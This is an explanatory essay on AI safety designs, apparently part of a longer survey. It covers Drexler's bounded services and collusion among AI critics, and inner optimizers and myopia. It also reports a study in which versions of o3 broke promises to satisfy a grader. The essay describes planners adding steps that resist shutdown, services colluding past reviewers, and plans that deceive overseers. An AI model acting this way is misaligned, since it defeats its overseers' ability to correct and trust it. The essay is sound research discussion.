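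Any ambiguity in the instructions only partly excuses the models. Christiano's assistant would know that its user wants to stay in control, so if it couldn't tell whether she wanted the last problem solved or the computer turned off, it would let the computer turn off or ask her. A model that edits the script instead isn't corrigible in his sense, even if it has no wish to survive.

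## Comprehensive AI services: many bounded systems instead of one agent

All the designs so far give a user like Nora one assistant and try to change how it chooses actions. Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) would instead divide the work among many AI systems. He presented the model in a London talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018), and then in a report of about 200 pages with the same title (Drexler, 2019).

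Shah summarized the report in an essay also called *Reframing Superintelligence* (Shah, 2019). He defined a service as an AI system that delivers a limited result for some task, using limited time and resources. A program that translates a letter for Nora's laboratory is a service in this sense, but an assistant told to look after the laboratory indefinitely is not.

### General ability without a general agent

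Drexler's main example is a program that translates text from one language to another. Knowledge of chemistry would improve its translations of chemistry books, and knowledge of human motives would improve its translations of novels, so an ideal translation program would contain knowledge about almost everything in the world. It would still only turn one piece of text into another. Drexler considers such a program superintelligent but not an agent.

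People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because he can solve hard problems, which he could still do if he never learned anything again. Drexler thinks discussions of superintelligence often confuse these two abilities. In machine learning they are easy to separate, because developers can run a learning process to produce a program and then use the program without further learning. A very general learning method can therefore produce a program that does only one job.

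No fixed set of services covers every task. Nora's laboratory may need a program that doesn't exist yet, such as one that recognizes a newly discovered parasite in microscope images. But building programs is also a task, and a service could do it by training a new program or combining existing ones, so the collection as a whole could take on any task. Drexler said in his talk that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

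The model allows for agents, such as a self-driving car, which Drexler would call an agent because it makes plans and acts on them. But developers make the car for a particular purpose, just as they make a translator, and the collection of services doesn't need an agent in charge. For large decisions, Drexler expected planning systems to offer people a choice. A military commander might ask for several plans that balance the effect on the enemy, civilian deaths and international opinion differently. Drexler thought powerful people would insist on having this choice because they wouldn't want a machine to guess their wishes.

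CAIS is partly a forecast of how AI will develop and partly advice on how to build it. The advice could still be good if the forecast turned out wrong.

### Faster research without a self-improving agent

Drexler started from how AI improves in practice. Researchers define a problem, decide what kinds of solution to consider, search for a good one and test it. If AI can eventually do every task that people do, it can do these too. Many older accounts of runaway progress instead describe a machine that rewrites its own program, becomes more intelligent, and uses that intelligence to rewrite itself again.

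Some of this automation existed by 2017. Programs already searched for better network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to define the range of designs. Drexler expected the human share of the work to shrink step by step. Suppose one service proposes changes to a training method, another runs the experiments, and a third measures the results. Developers add the best change to their toolkit and use it to build better versions of all three services. The new versions do the next round of research faster, even though no service rewrites itself.

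A better learning algorithm doesn't affect the world until somebody builds an application with it. Drexler therefore thought that basic research could run fast with little supervision, while people concentrated on the applications, where they have to explain what they want anyway.

Drexler's argument shows that rapid progress doesn't require a single self-improving agent. He still thought somebody would probably build one unless others prevented it, because advanced services would make such an agent easier to build. He hoped that people would first use the services to prepare strong defenses.

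In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why there would be time for that, since anyone in a hurry could use the same services to build a general agent as soon as the services were good enough. Shah guessed that long-term planning might need a separate breakthrough, since existing methods all produced systems that optimize over a limited period. He agreed that the arguments for such a delay weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

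### How the design removes instrumental drives

Unlike the coffee robot, a service should have no reason to guard its switch if four conditions hold:

- **Its task ends.** A translator gains nothing by staying on after it has returned the text.
- **Its reward doesn't carry over.** Developers score each run separately, so a service earns nothing by preparing for the next one.
- **Its resources come from outside.** People or other systems decide how much computing power, memory and information it gets, and improving it is a job for a different service.
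- **Separate systems check its work.** They can review its proposal, offer a competing one or search for flaws.

Nick Bostrom had argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Writers on AI risk often use this to warn that a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible goal. Drexler pointed out that such a machine could equally have a bounded goal, such as translating a page, that ends when the task is done.

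A narrow subject isn't enough, though. Around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that a machine whose only goal was to play the best possible chess might convert everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Extra machinery wouldn't help a machine whose task is to find the best move it can in one minute on one computer.

Drexler also expected strong optimization to make services safer. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because engineers who optimize it for speed leave out what it doesn't need. Similarly, if developers penalize computing time, a translator that plans anything besides translations will lose to one that doesn't. But this works only if developers penalize both resource use and side effects.

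A time limit removes only the drives whose benefits would come after the limit. Shah noted that a service could still pursue a subgoal that helps before its time runs out. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked Shah whether a service would seize extra resources if it could use them for its task. Shah said yes, but hoped that no service would be able to seize and use very much in the time it had. That depends on how fast the service is, because a fast program with internet access can do a lot in an hour.

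Shah also thought Drexler had not addressed the more worrying case of a system that learns or plans while it runs. Such a system might store its plans in external memory and continue them in ways its training never covered.

Drexler accepted that something like the instrumental drives would appear in the collection of services as a whole. People keep useful software, companies compete for better hardware, and services that earn money get more computers. Nobody has to plan the overall result. He called these tendencies tropisms, after the growth of plants toward light, and compared them to the tendencies of an economy, which has no will. The comparison is fair but only partly reassuring, since an economy can deplete fish stocks without anyone intending it.

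### An hour at a time

In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah illustrated CAIS with two services, a planner and an executor, that each work for an hour. Suppose Nora uses them to move twenty years of laboratory records to a new computer system, which takes about 400 hours.

1. The planner spends an hour dividing the project into steps. Reviewers score the plan, and the planner stops.
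2. An executor reads the plan and spends an hour on the next step. Before it stops, it leaves a note, such as "Records for 2006 copied. Two files damaged. Ask Nora for the originals."
3. Reviewers score the hour's work and the note. A new executor reads the plan and the note, and continues.

If the executors work eight hours a day, five days a week, the project takes ten weeks. None of them receives any reward for what happens after its hour of work.

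Suppose an executor could spend a few minutes giving later executors unlimited access to the laboratory's computers. Doing so would lower its own score and raise only later executors' scores, so it has no reason to do it, just as Arthur has no reason to disable the monitor. An executor that optimized the project's total score might do it, and Shah rejected the version of CAIS in which services optimize their total reward over all time.

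He conceded that a service with a time limit "could still be goal-directed." The limit restricts how far ahead the service plans, but not how hard it tries to complete its task. An executor with an hour to finish its step might search for any way to do so in that time, including a way around a locked folder.

The planner and the executors together pursue a much longer-term goal, which is contained in the plan and the notes. Someone who knew only that they were moving the records could predict most of what they would do for ten weeks, including how they would deal with damaged files. By the test in Shah's introductory essay, the combination is goal-directed, though no part of it looks more than an hour ahead.

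This is still safer than a single agent that cares about the whole project. If Nora cancels the move in the third week, the executor working that week has no reason of its own to save the fourth week's work. She can also read the plan and change it. But the plan itself may include steps that protect the project. Suppose the planner can raise the chance of finishing from 80% to 90% by adding a step that creates a second administrator account, in case Nora closes the first. If reviewers score plans by their chance of success, the planner will include the step, and a later executor will create the account because the step is in the plan. The planner will leave it out if reviewers instead score plans by what Nora would accept after thinking about it.

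The notes create a similar problem. If reviewers score a note by how well the next executor does, the reward depends on the next hour's work, and a chain of such scores could reach the end of the project. Developers could also keep only the planners whose plans had succeeded after ten weeks. Each planner would still run for just an hour, but the developers would have selected it for results ten weeks away. For the same reason, Farquhar and colleagues ruled out basing approval on outcomes.

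Dai raised a more frightening case in the comments on Shah's summary. He asked why a bounded planner's plan to cure cancer wouldn't involve deceiving people who might stop it, or even human extinction. Shah replied that the instrumental subgoals would then be "one level up," in the plan and not in the service that wrote it. He felt this made them easier to deal with but couldn't really explain why. People could read the plan, or ask for one that interprets their request sensibly.

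Dai had already imagined someone skipping this precaution to build a general agent quickly. Instead of asking for plans that people could understand, this person would optimize plans for machines to carry out directly. Another reader thought Drexler would object to the request to "cure cancer", since he wanted people to break it into smaller tasks and restrict access to the most powerful planners. The reader found this plausible but considered it one of the weakest parts of the model, because it assumes that fairly responsible organizations will have such planners well before anyone else has equally powerful AI.

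### When the collection acts as one agent

Dai also suggested that someone could get a general agent just by connecting a planner to an executor and giving the executor internet access. Shah thought this system would still differ in an important way from an opaque agent with a fixed goal, which might prevent people from changing that goal. Nobody would have trained the combined system toward a single lasting goal. Its goals would depend on what people asked the planner to do, and they could inspect its plans.

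Drexler's more theoretical reply was that a collection of services need not maximize anything, even if each service maximizes its own expected utility. Economists have no standard way to combine several agents' utilities into one, and rational agents who interact can end up with a result that is worse for all of them than some alternative. Services can also have opposed tasks. Nora might ask one service to propose a way of storing samples and another to find fault with it. Treating the two as one agent would hide that she can question the critic separately.

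The example shows that a collection of services need not be an agent, though some collections may act like one. Its planner and executors cooperate because their designers want them to. Drexler wrote that there is "no bright line" between agents and other systems, and he called for research on how services might develop unintended agent-like behavior.

*Comments on CAIS* (Ngo, 2019), written after Ngo had talked with Drexler several times, describes how this could happen. Suppose the head of a company takes strategic advice from one AI system and has another carry it out. Once she can no longer improve on either, the company has no reason to keep her. It combines the two systems and gives the result a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this scenario was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

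Shah thought people could remain in charge the way he does when he uses Google Maps. He nearly always follows its directions but checks that they don't lead onto a closed road. This didn't reassure Ngo, who thought the AI would be doing the job of a chief executive, with people acting like a board of directors ready to stop it.

Ngo expected that combining services for new tasks would require an overseer service with a broad understanding of the world, which might need to run for a very long time to carry out complicated plans. If the overseer had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to achieve them. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into smaller services as well. Their disagreement would then be about whether the divided version could compete with an undivided one.

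Ngo summed up his objections as a dilemma. The more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make sure it is safe, but less powerful services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. An hour-long executor seems powerful enough to handle the laboratory's records, but it may not be powerful enough to run a company.

### Whether an integrated system would work better

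In his talk, Drexler asked what reward function anyone would use to train a single system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and robot tennis. He saw no reason to treat these as one task. He also thought a single general agent seemed simpler than a set of services only because people didn't look inside it. It would need all the services' abilities and a way to coordinate them, and it would be harder to inspect.

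Shah disagreed, because deep learning had repeatedly moved toward end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system on the final result instead of designing its parts separately. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing. He expected services to come first, because they need less computing power, but thought integrated systems would gradually replace them.

Ngo doubted that people could divide every task sensibly. While writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of them that changed as he wrote, and he didn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He accepted that a general system might have parts, but thought training would find better ones than people could specify. Having useful parts wouldn't make such a system safe, just as having a brain with useful lobes doesn't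 make a person safe.

The independent writer Gwern Branwen had made a related argument in 2016. In Branwen's view, a system that can act should learn better than one that only answers questions, because it can also choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend time on.

One reader of Shah's summary suggested a compromise in which developers keep the services separate but train them together. For example, a language service might pass its output to a translator and a spelling corrector, whose errors would help train it. Shah thought this was possible, but expected the information passed between services to become harder for people to read. Joint training would also weaken the condition that reward doesn't carry over, because the language service would now be trained on what happens after it has finished.

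Drexler had imagined specialized systems for specialized services, but when he reassessed his report in 2023, he noted that language models, a single general technology, could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this significantly weakened, but didn't refute, his argument that a general agent would be more complicated than a set of services. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and that people would probably build them.

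Drexler still believed that the abstract model fitted reality well. Developers adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, and the same model can translate a letter and then stop. He knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent would be more valuable or safer. One reader replied that such an agent could be very valuable to someone who just wanted it to earn money without supervision. Drexler did find it worrying that language models can imitate so many kinds of character, because this means they can also play the part of a dangerous agent, whether or not they have any rational reason to.

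Shah and Ngo were therefore closer to being right about integration, but an integrated model doesn't have to work as one continuous agent. The success of integrated models causes a different problem for CAIS, because if developers build most services from a few general models, the systems that check one another may be very similar.

### Collusion between services

Checks by other services are useless if the services collude against the people who rely on them. For example, one service might propose a design with a hidden flaw, and a reviewing service that shared its aim might approve it. Drexler listed conditions that make such collusion easier or harder.

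| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A plan that works even if some refuse to join | A plan that fails unless all of them join |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Repeated decisions that everyone can see | Single decisions that are mostly hidden |
| Shared knowledge of these circumstances | Little shared knowledge |

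Drexler thought developers would have practical reasons to choose the conditions on the right. To get good answers, they would ask several different systems for proposals and have several others criticize the proposals. Any one critic could expose a deception. The systems would keep no memory between questions, and each would receive only the information needed for its own task.

Suppose ten critics review a flawed proposal, and each has a 50% chance of reporting the flaw. The chance that none of them reports it is 1 in 1,024 if they decide independently, but 1 in 2 if they are copies that always respond alike. Having many critics therefore helps little if they all fail in the same cases, even if they don't intend to collude.

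Having many systems is also less of an obstacle to plans that work even if some of them refuse to join. A deception that has to get past every critic fails if one of them exposes it, but agents trying to break into a computer only need enough participants. Having more agents may even help, because they can divide the work.

Some writers had imagined superintelligent systems that infer one another's existence and cooperate without communicating. Drexler replied that systems that intelligent would also infer that some others were unlike them, including judges tasked with exposing them, and would see that collusion was risky. This is a good reply if such judges exist, but it would be much weaker if developers saved money by running the same model in every role.

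In 2023 Drexler noted that developers could make language models differ through training and instructions, and that communication and lasting memory were optional. But services often need communication and lasting memory. The executors in the records project can't continue one another's work without notes, and several executors working at once would need to exchange messages. So developers who want long projects must allow some of the conditions Drexler wanted to avoid. He also assumed that developers can control what information reaches each system, which gets harder as the systems exchange more messages.

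More recent research has studied such groups directly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, includes collusion among the main ways in which groups of AI agents can fail, and warns that a group can develop goals or abilities that none of its members has. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, returns to a possibility close to Drexler's model, that general intelligence might first appear in a network of less general agents. It proposes controlled markets in which people could audit the agents' dealings.

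## Objections that apply to every design

Any of these designs, including Drexler's services, could turn out badly even if its description sounds safe. Developers might find a goal-directed agent more useful, or training might produce an unintended goal. A system with conflicting preferences might resolve the conflict and become more goal-directed. A plan can also do harm even if the system that writes it never carries it out. Critics raised these objections between 2019 and 2021.

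### What goal-directed agents offer

In the discussion under *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Wei Dai named three advantages of goal-directed agents that he thought other designs would struggle to match.

One objection is that a theory of goal-directed agents already exists. Researchers know a good deal about agents that maximize expected utility and may one day be able to work out rigorously which of them are safe. Dai wasn't sure that a comparable theory of corrigibility was possible. Shah replied that he would prefer a formal solution but didn't think there was time for one, and that an informal solution would very likely be good enough. Dai answered that theory also makes informal reasoning clearer, and that he found corrigible agents confusing to think about. Shah strongly agreed and called this the biggest downside of trying to build agents without goals. Cohen and Hudson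 have since proved some results about alternatives, but each result covers one design and makes strong assumptions.

Dai also argued that goal-directed agents are efficient without extra work, because they look for the best way to reach their goal. Designers of an alternative have to make it both safe and efficient, and competition may push them to make it more and more like a goal-directed agent. Shah replied that a system that might cause a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks. For example, if a goal-directed agent earns a company 120 but has a 1% chance of causing 5,000 in damage, it is worth only 70 on average, less than a safe alternative that earns 100. But if the company would go bankrupt after losing 1,000 and leave the rest of the damage to others, the agent is worth 110 to the company, which will choose it. Shah knew that people might also underestimate the danger or race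 each other. He hoped to convince them, but conceded that Dai's point had changed his view significantly.

A reviewer of Shah's essay on coherence later raised the same objection, doubting that a person could do a sizable share of the planning without making the system uncompetitive. The reviewer also thought that defending the world against other people's dangerous AI would require sophisticated long-term plans. Shah answered that the person and the AI together must pursue a goal, but the AI alone need not. Depending on how much competition they faced, people could give the AI anything from a new instruction every minute to a single instruction for all time. They could also use AI to give better feedback, and laws could reduce the competition.

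But an instruction every minute is too slow for some work. Another commenter pointed out that some automatic missile defenses already give their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, so Shah's compromise is more plausible for the laboratory's records than for missile defense.

Dai's remaining argument for goal-directed agents is that the alternatives mostly rely on people to guide the system, and people can be corrupt or easy to manipulate, and their values can drift. Shah replied that a goal-directed agent has the same problem because its goal also comes from people. Dai suggested pointing the agent at what idealized people would want. Shah asked why real people couldn't just tell another kind of system to follow the idealized people's judgment. Dai answered that somebody might corrupt the real people before that became possible. An agent with a fixed goal of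 deferring to idealized people would not depend on the real people's decision.

Shah agreed that such an agent could solve the problem and that it wasn't clear whether an alternative could. But designers would have to specify "what idealized people would want" correctly, and mistakes of this kind were why he looked at alternatives.

### Goals that training may produce

Developers who choose one of the alternatives still have to train it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and four co-authors described how training might produce a goal-directed system anyway:

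1. Developers choose a measure of performance, and training repeatedly adjusts a network to score better on it.
2. If the tasks are varied enough, a network that searches for good actions may score better than one that stores a rule for every case.
3. Such a search needs a standard for comparing actions. Training affects this standard only through the behavior it leads to, so a wrong standard can survive if it leads to good behavior during training.
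4. In new circumstances, the wrong standard may lead to bad behavior.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger divided the problem of aligning AI into outer alignment, which means getting the training objective to match what people want, and inner alignment, which means getting the network's own objective to match the training objective. In one experiment, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. This shows that training can teach the wrong aim, though the agent may have followed a simple habit without searching for anything.

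The objection applies whatever the developers reward. A network trained to win approval, copy Nora or finish an hour's work may end up with some other aim that happened to produce the right behavior. Christiano had early doubts of this kind about finding an approval-directed agent by black-box search.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August 2019, Shah guessed that if people reached general AI within two decades by essentially current techniques, there was about a 70% chance that it would be an inner optimizer. But he expected a mishmash of heuristics that, like a person, couldn't be separated into a goal and the intelligence that serves it. This made him less confident in arguments about a powerful intelligence with the wrong goal plugged in, though he didn't claim that it would make the system safe.

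### Whether episodes keep goals short

Shah also thought that training in episodes should favor inner optimizers that care only about the current episode. If one of Nora's executors spent part of its hour securing access for later ones, it would copy fewer records and score lower, so training would select against it. *IID vs Myopia*, a forum essay, similarly argues that if episodes are separate, a strategy spanning several of them has no benefit, so a system has no need to learn it.

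This argument works against agents that give up reward now to gain something later. But an executor that cares about next week might also copy records for the whole hour, because it expects developers to keep a system that scores well. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such aims "beyond-episode" goals. Of the arguments he knows against expecting such a system, the main one based on the system's own properties is that it needs extra reasoning to get from its distant aim to the conclusion that it should do well in training. If that reasoning takes little time, training may hardly penalize it.

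Dai, in a separate discussion, asked whether training could get stuck on a farsighted agent because every small change would lower its score. He came to think this unlikely, because a network probably has some numbers that control how far ahead it plans, and training could keep reducing them. Another researcher replied that the end of an episode is an artificial boundary. For example, an agent trained in hour-long episodes might learn to value each minute slightly less than the one before. The sixty-first minute would still have some value under that rule, so an agent working in the real world may carry on past the boundary. Dai still doubted the approach of ruling out particular failures. He suspected that a network's aims could go wrong in so many ways that researchers should try to solve the general problem.

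Even an agent that cares only about the current episode might act as if it cared about other episodes. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers an agent whose action might be swapped with a similar agent's in another episode. If a swap is likely enough, an action that helps the agent's own episode at another's expense may hurt its own, so the agent cooperates. An agent that can't tell whether it is in training or in use could also have a short-term reason to deceive.

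An experiment from October 2026, reported in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, supports part of Shah's argument. It trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to decide which information to request before answering a question, with a penalty for each request. Networks rewarded for the immediate value of each request behaved much like a planner that looks one step ahead, while those rewarded for the final outcome behaved much like an ideal long-range planner.

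The experimenters then varied γ, the weight on later rewards. The behavior switched from one kind to the other when γ was between 0.50 and 0.70. At 0.50, a reward three steps later counts for one-eighth of its value, and at 0.70 for about a third. Here the reward's horizon did affect the behavior's horizon. But the experiment concerns steps within an episode, so it doesn't test whether an agent might care about what happens after the episode ends.

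### A planner inside a small network

For several years nobody had a clear example of an inner optimizer that acts in an environment. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues claim to have found one in a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the level impossible. The researchers who trained the network rewarded it for solving levels and didn't build in a planner or a model of the game.

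Taufeeque and colleagues examined the network's 96 channels, each a grid with one number per board square. They identified 59 that store the paths the player or the boxes will take. A high number in a "down" channel means a box on that square will move down. To check this, they erased what the channels had stored from earlier moments and let the network recompute the channels from the current view of the board.

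| Channels erased | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

They could also change the agent's next move by editing the channels for box and player movements, which worked in 88.1% of attempts.

The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path hits a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and cancel it, so another path can take its place. If two paths remain, the stronger one suppresses the other. Earlier in 2025, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* also found signs of a search inside a Sokoban agent.

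The network compares paths by a different standard from the reward that trained it. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1, so a shorter solution earns more, but the path channels don't measure length. The network usually takes the shorter path only because that path connects to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

This study is good evidence for the first three steps of Hubinger's argument, at least in a small network. But the difference it found is harmless, and nothing suggests that the network has any goal beyond solving the puzzle. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents optimize a goal internally.

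### Models that work for the grader

Language models are too complicated for anyone to read their plans directly, so researchers have to infer their aims from behavior. This is difficult because a model that does what its developers intend will behave the same way as one that does whatever gets a high score, as long as the automatic grader rewards the intended behavior.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other's, these preferences are reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

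The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. They ran each test about 300 times. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
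| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader would reward, even when that went against the leadership's wishes. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with neutral choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions increasingly sided with the grader. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so later versions were not just following the documents more closely in general.

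An early form of the method had failed. The researchers trained models to please one authority, then gave them documents about only one other authority. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Setting two authorities against each other solved this problem, and the method then identified the authority that each model had learned to please.

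They also tested gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. Its behavior shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points. In a version trained to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points.

Højmark and colleagues take these results as evidence that reinforcement learning can make models seek reward. The tests don't show that the models have a goal extending beyond the episode. A model may seek a high score for its own sake or to keep developers from changing it, and these motives look the same while a grader is present. The results are also consistent with Shah's expectation that training favors short-term aims, since a high score is a short-term aim. Customers did not use these versions of o3, and the researchers say their findings hold only for the kinds of tasks they tested.

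For approval-directed agents this is still bad news, because it makes Christiano's old worry about agents that pursue high ratings much less hypothetical.

### Pressure toward coherence

Processes other than training could also turn an alternative design into a goal-directed agent. Shah showed that a robot can twitch at random and still maximize some utility function, so coherence doesn't imply having a goal. Grace accepts that such a robot is possible but argues that the risk depends on which systems are likely, not on which are logically possible. Requiring coherence can make some kinds of behavior more common even if it rules none out.

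Her example is an assistant that buys a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, and then saves $1 by giving up the right to use the gym except in the evening. It now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the one it first bought for $5. If the assistant internally prefers a better membership and prefers to save money, but weighs the two differently each time, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change, even though an observer could say that it simply likes this sequence of deals.

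Grace sees three ways for this pressure to act. The system may correct itself, its makers may correct it, or more coherent systems may outcompete it. For a system to correct itself, several things must already be true:

- it has internal states that work like preferences, and doesn't merely tend to behave in certain ways;
- those preferences conflict;
- it can notice the conflict, has some reason to care about it, and is able to change itself.

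The twitching robot meets none of these conditions if it has no preferences. An agent with a strange but consistent preference, such as always paying more for red balls on Tuesdays, has no internal pressure to change either, because it has no inconsistency to correct.

An agent's owner may disagree with its choices. If she wouldn't pay $13 for a red ball and the agent buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, she has a reason to change the agent. Pressure from makers can therefore affect a system that has no preferences of its own. If Nora runs a collection of services, and one deletes duplicate records while another keeps restoring them, she will fix the conflict. The collection will then get better at pursuing a single aim, which is hers.

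Grace suggests that coherence usually makes a system more goal-directed because it removes waste. A company that keeps switching among three chief executives with different priorities achieves less than it would under any one of them. Similarly, an agent that stops working against itself will probably keep roughly the aims it had and pursue them more effectively, rather than develop an elaborate preference for its own twitches.

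She offers these as plausible guesses and doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. Nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and it hasn't made people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), David Krueger, another AI safety researcher, questioned the related claim that AI systems tend to become more rational. He thought Omohundro's argument for it assumed a system that was already fairly rational. In the discussion, Shah said the tendency would hold only to the extent that people built a goal-directed agent. Krueger considered that reasonable but uncertain, and was more worried about people's incentives to build such agents.

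The pressure Grace describes therefore matters most for designs that already have something like preferences, such as Thornley's agent or a narrow value learner. It matters less for a program that translates a letter and stops, unless its makers have a reason to turn it into something else.

### Plans that are dangerous to follow

Yudkowsky's objection, which he discussed with Ngo and Shah in late 2021, applies even to a system with no preferences about what people do with its answers. He thinks somebody will eventually destroy the world with powerful AI unless someone else first uses AI to do something drastic enough to prevent it. A plan for doing that must work despite many obstacles, so a system looking for one has to forecast what might happen, notice what could go wrong and search for ways around it.

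Yudkowsky thinks the danger lies in the search for a plan. If the search optimizes for something slightly different from what people meant, the plan it finds may include steps to gain power or prevent interference, because plans with such steps are more likely to succeed. People who follow the plan without understanding what those steps are for will carry them out themselves. Dai had raised the same worry about a bounded service that plans a cure for cancer.

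Ngo proposed several ways around this. People might use AI systems with limited generality to do better research on AI safety, which doesn't seem to require long-term plans in the world. A more general system might only state plans and leave people to act on them. Designers might also constrain how a system reasons, or have it look for plans with certain properties, such as deference to the user, instead of plans that produce a certain outcome.

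Yudkowsky thought that having an AI only state plans, for people to carry out, was no significant improvement. He argued that plans powerful enough to save the world are also powerful enough to be dangerous, and that a system whose plans are too weak to do harm is "strategically isomorphic to a rock." He made a similar argument about using AI for safety research, saying that the danger comes from how powerful the work is, not from how the system does it. According to Shah's summary, Yudkowsky thought a system's reasoning could be constrained, but that this is difficult because constraints tend to weaken the search, and that the first general AI systems probably won't have them.

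He accused optimists of using one example to show that an AI that only helps people would be powerful and a different one to show that it would be safe. Their powerful AI designs factories made of proteins, which then build molecular machines, while their safe AI gives a mathematician a hint. A real plan for the machines might contain megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, and nobody could check what all those instructions would do.

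Ngo thought plenty of people would use AI in ways that could destroy the world, so he didn't rely on them to refuse dangerous plans. But he denied that every general intelligence is capable of destroying the world. People, for example, are generally intelligent but don't have that ability. There may be many AI systems that are useful but not capable enough to destroy the world.

Shah strongly agreed that the kind of search Yudkowsky described is frightening and that high-impact plans require it, but he was more optimistic for three reasons. First, he thought safeguards that don't solve the problem can still raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes fatal. For instance, a system that only states plans can cause extinction only through a plan complicated enough to fool everyone who carries it out. Second, he thought there was a reasonable chance that the search would aim at something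 good enough to avoid catastrophe, even without much work on alignment. Third, he expected some agreement not to build the riskiest systems.

Reviewers have a good chance of catching a plan with several suspicious steps that they can understand. But if the steps are instructions for placing atoms, reviewers may not notice any that are suspicious, in which case the safeguard fails. Shah's first reason therefore holds only if plans that people can understand are useful enough.

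Shah thought the debate should have spent more time on whether limited systems could improve AI safety research. He expected AI to improve gradually, as its rules of thumb became less shallow, so that useful systems would come before ones that could produce plans that fool their readers. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change from a large collection of rules of thumb to a system that really plans. If the change is sharp, there may be little time in which AI can help with the research but cannot yet produce such deceptive plans.
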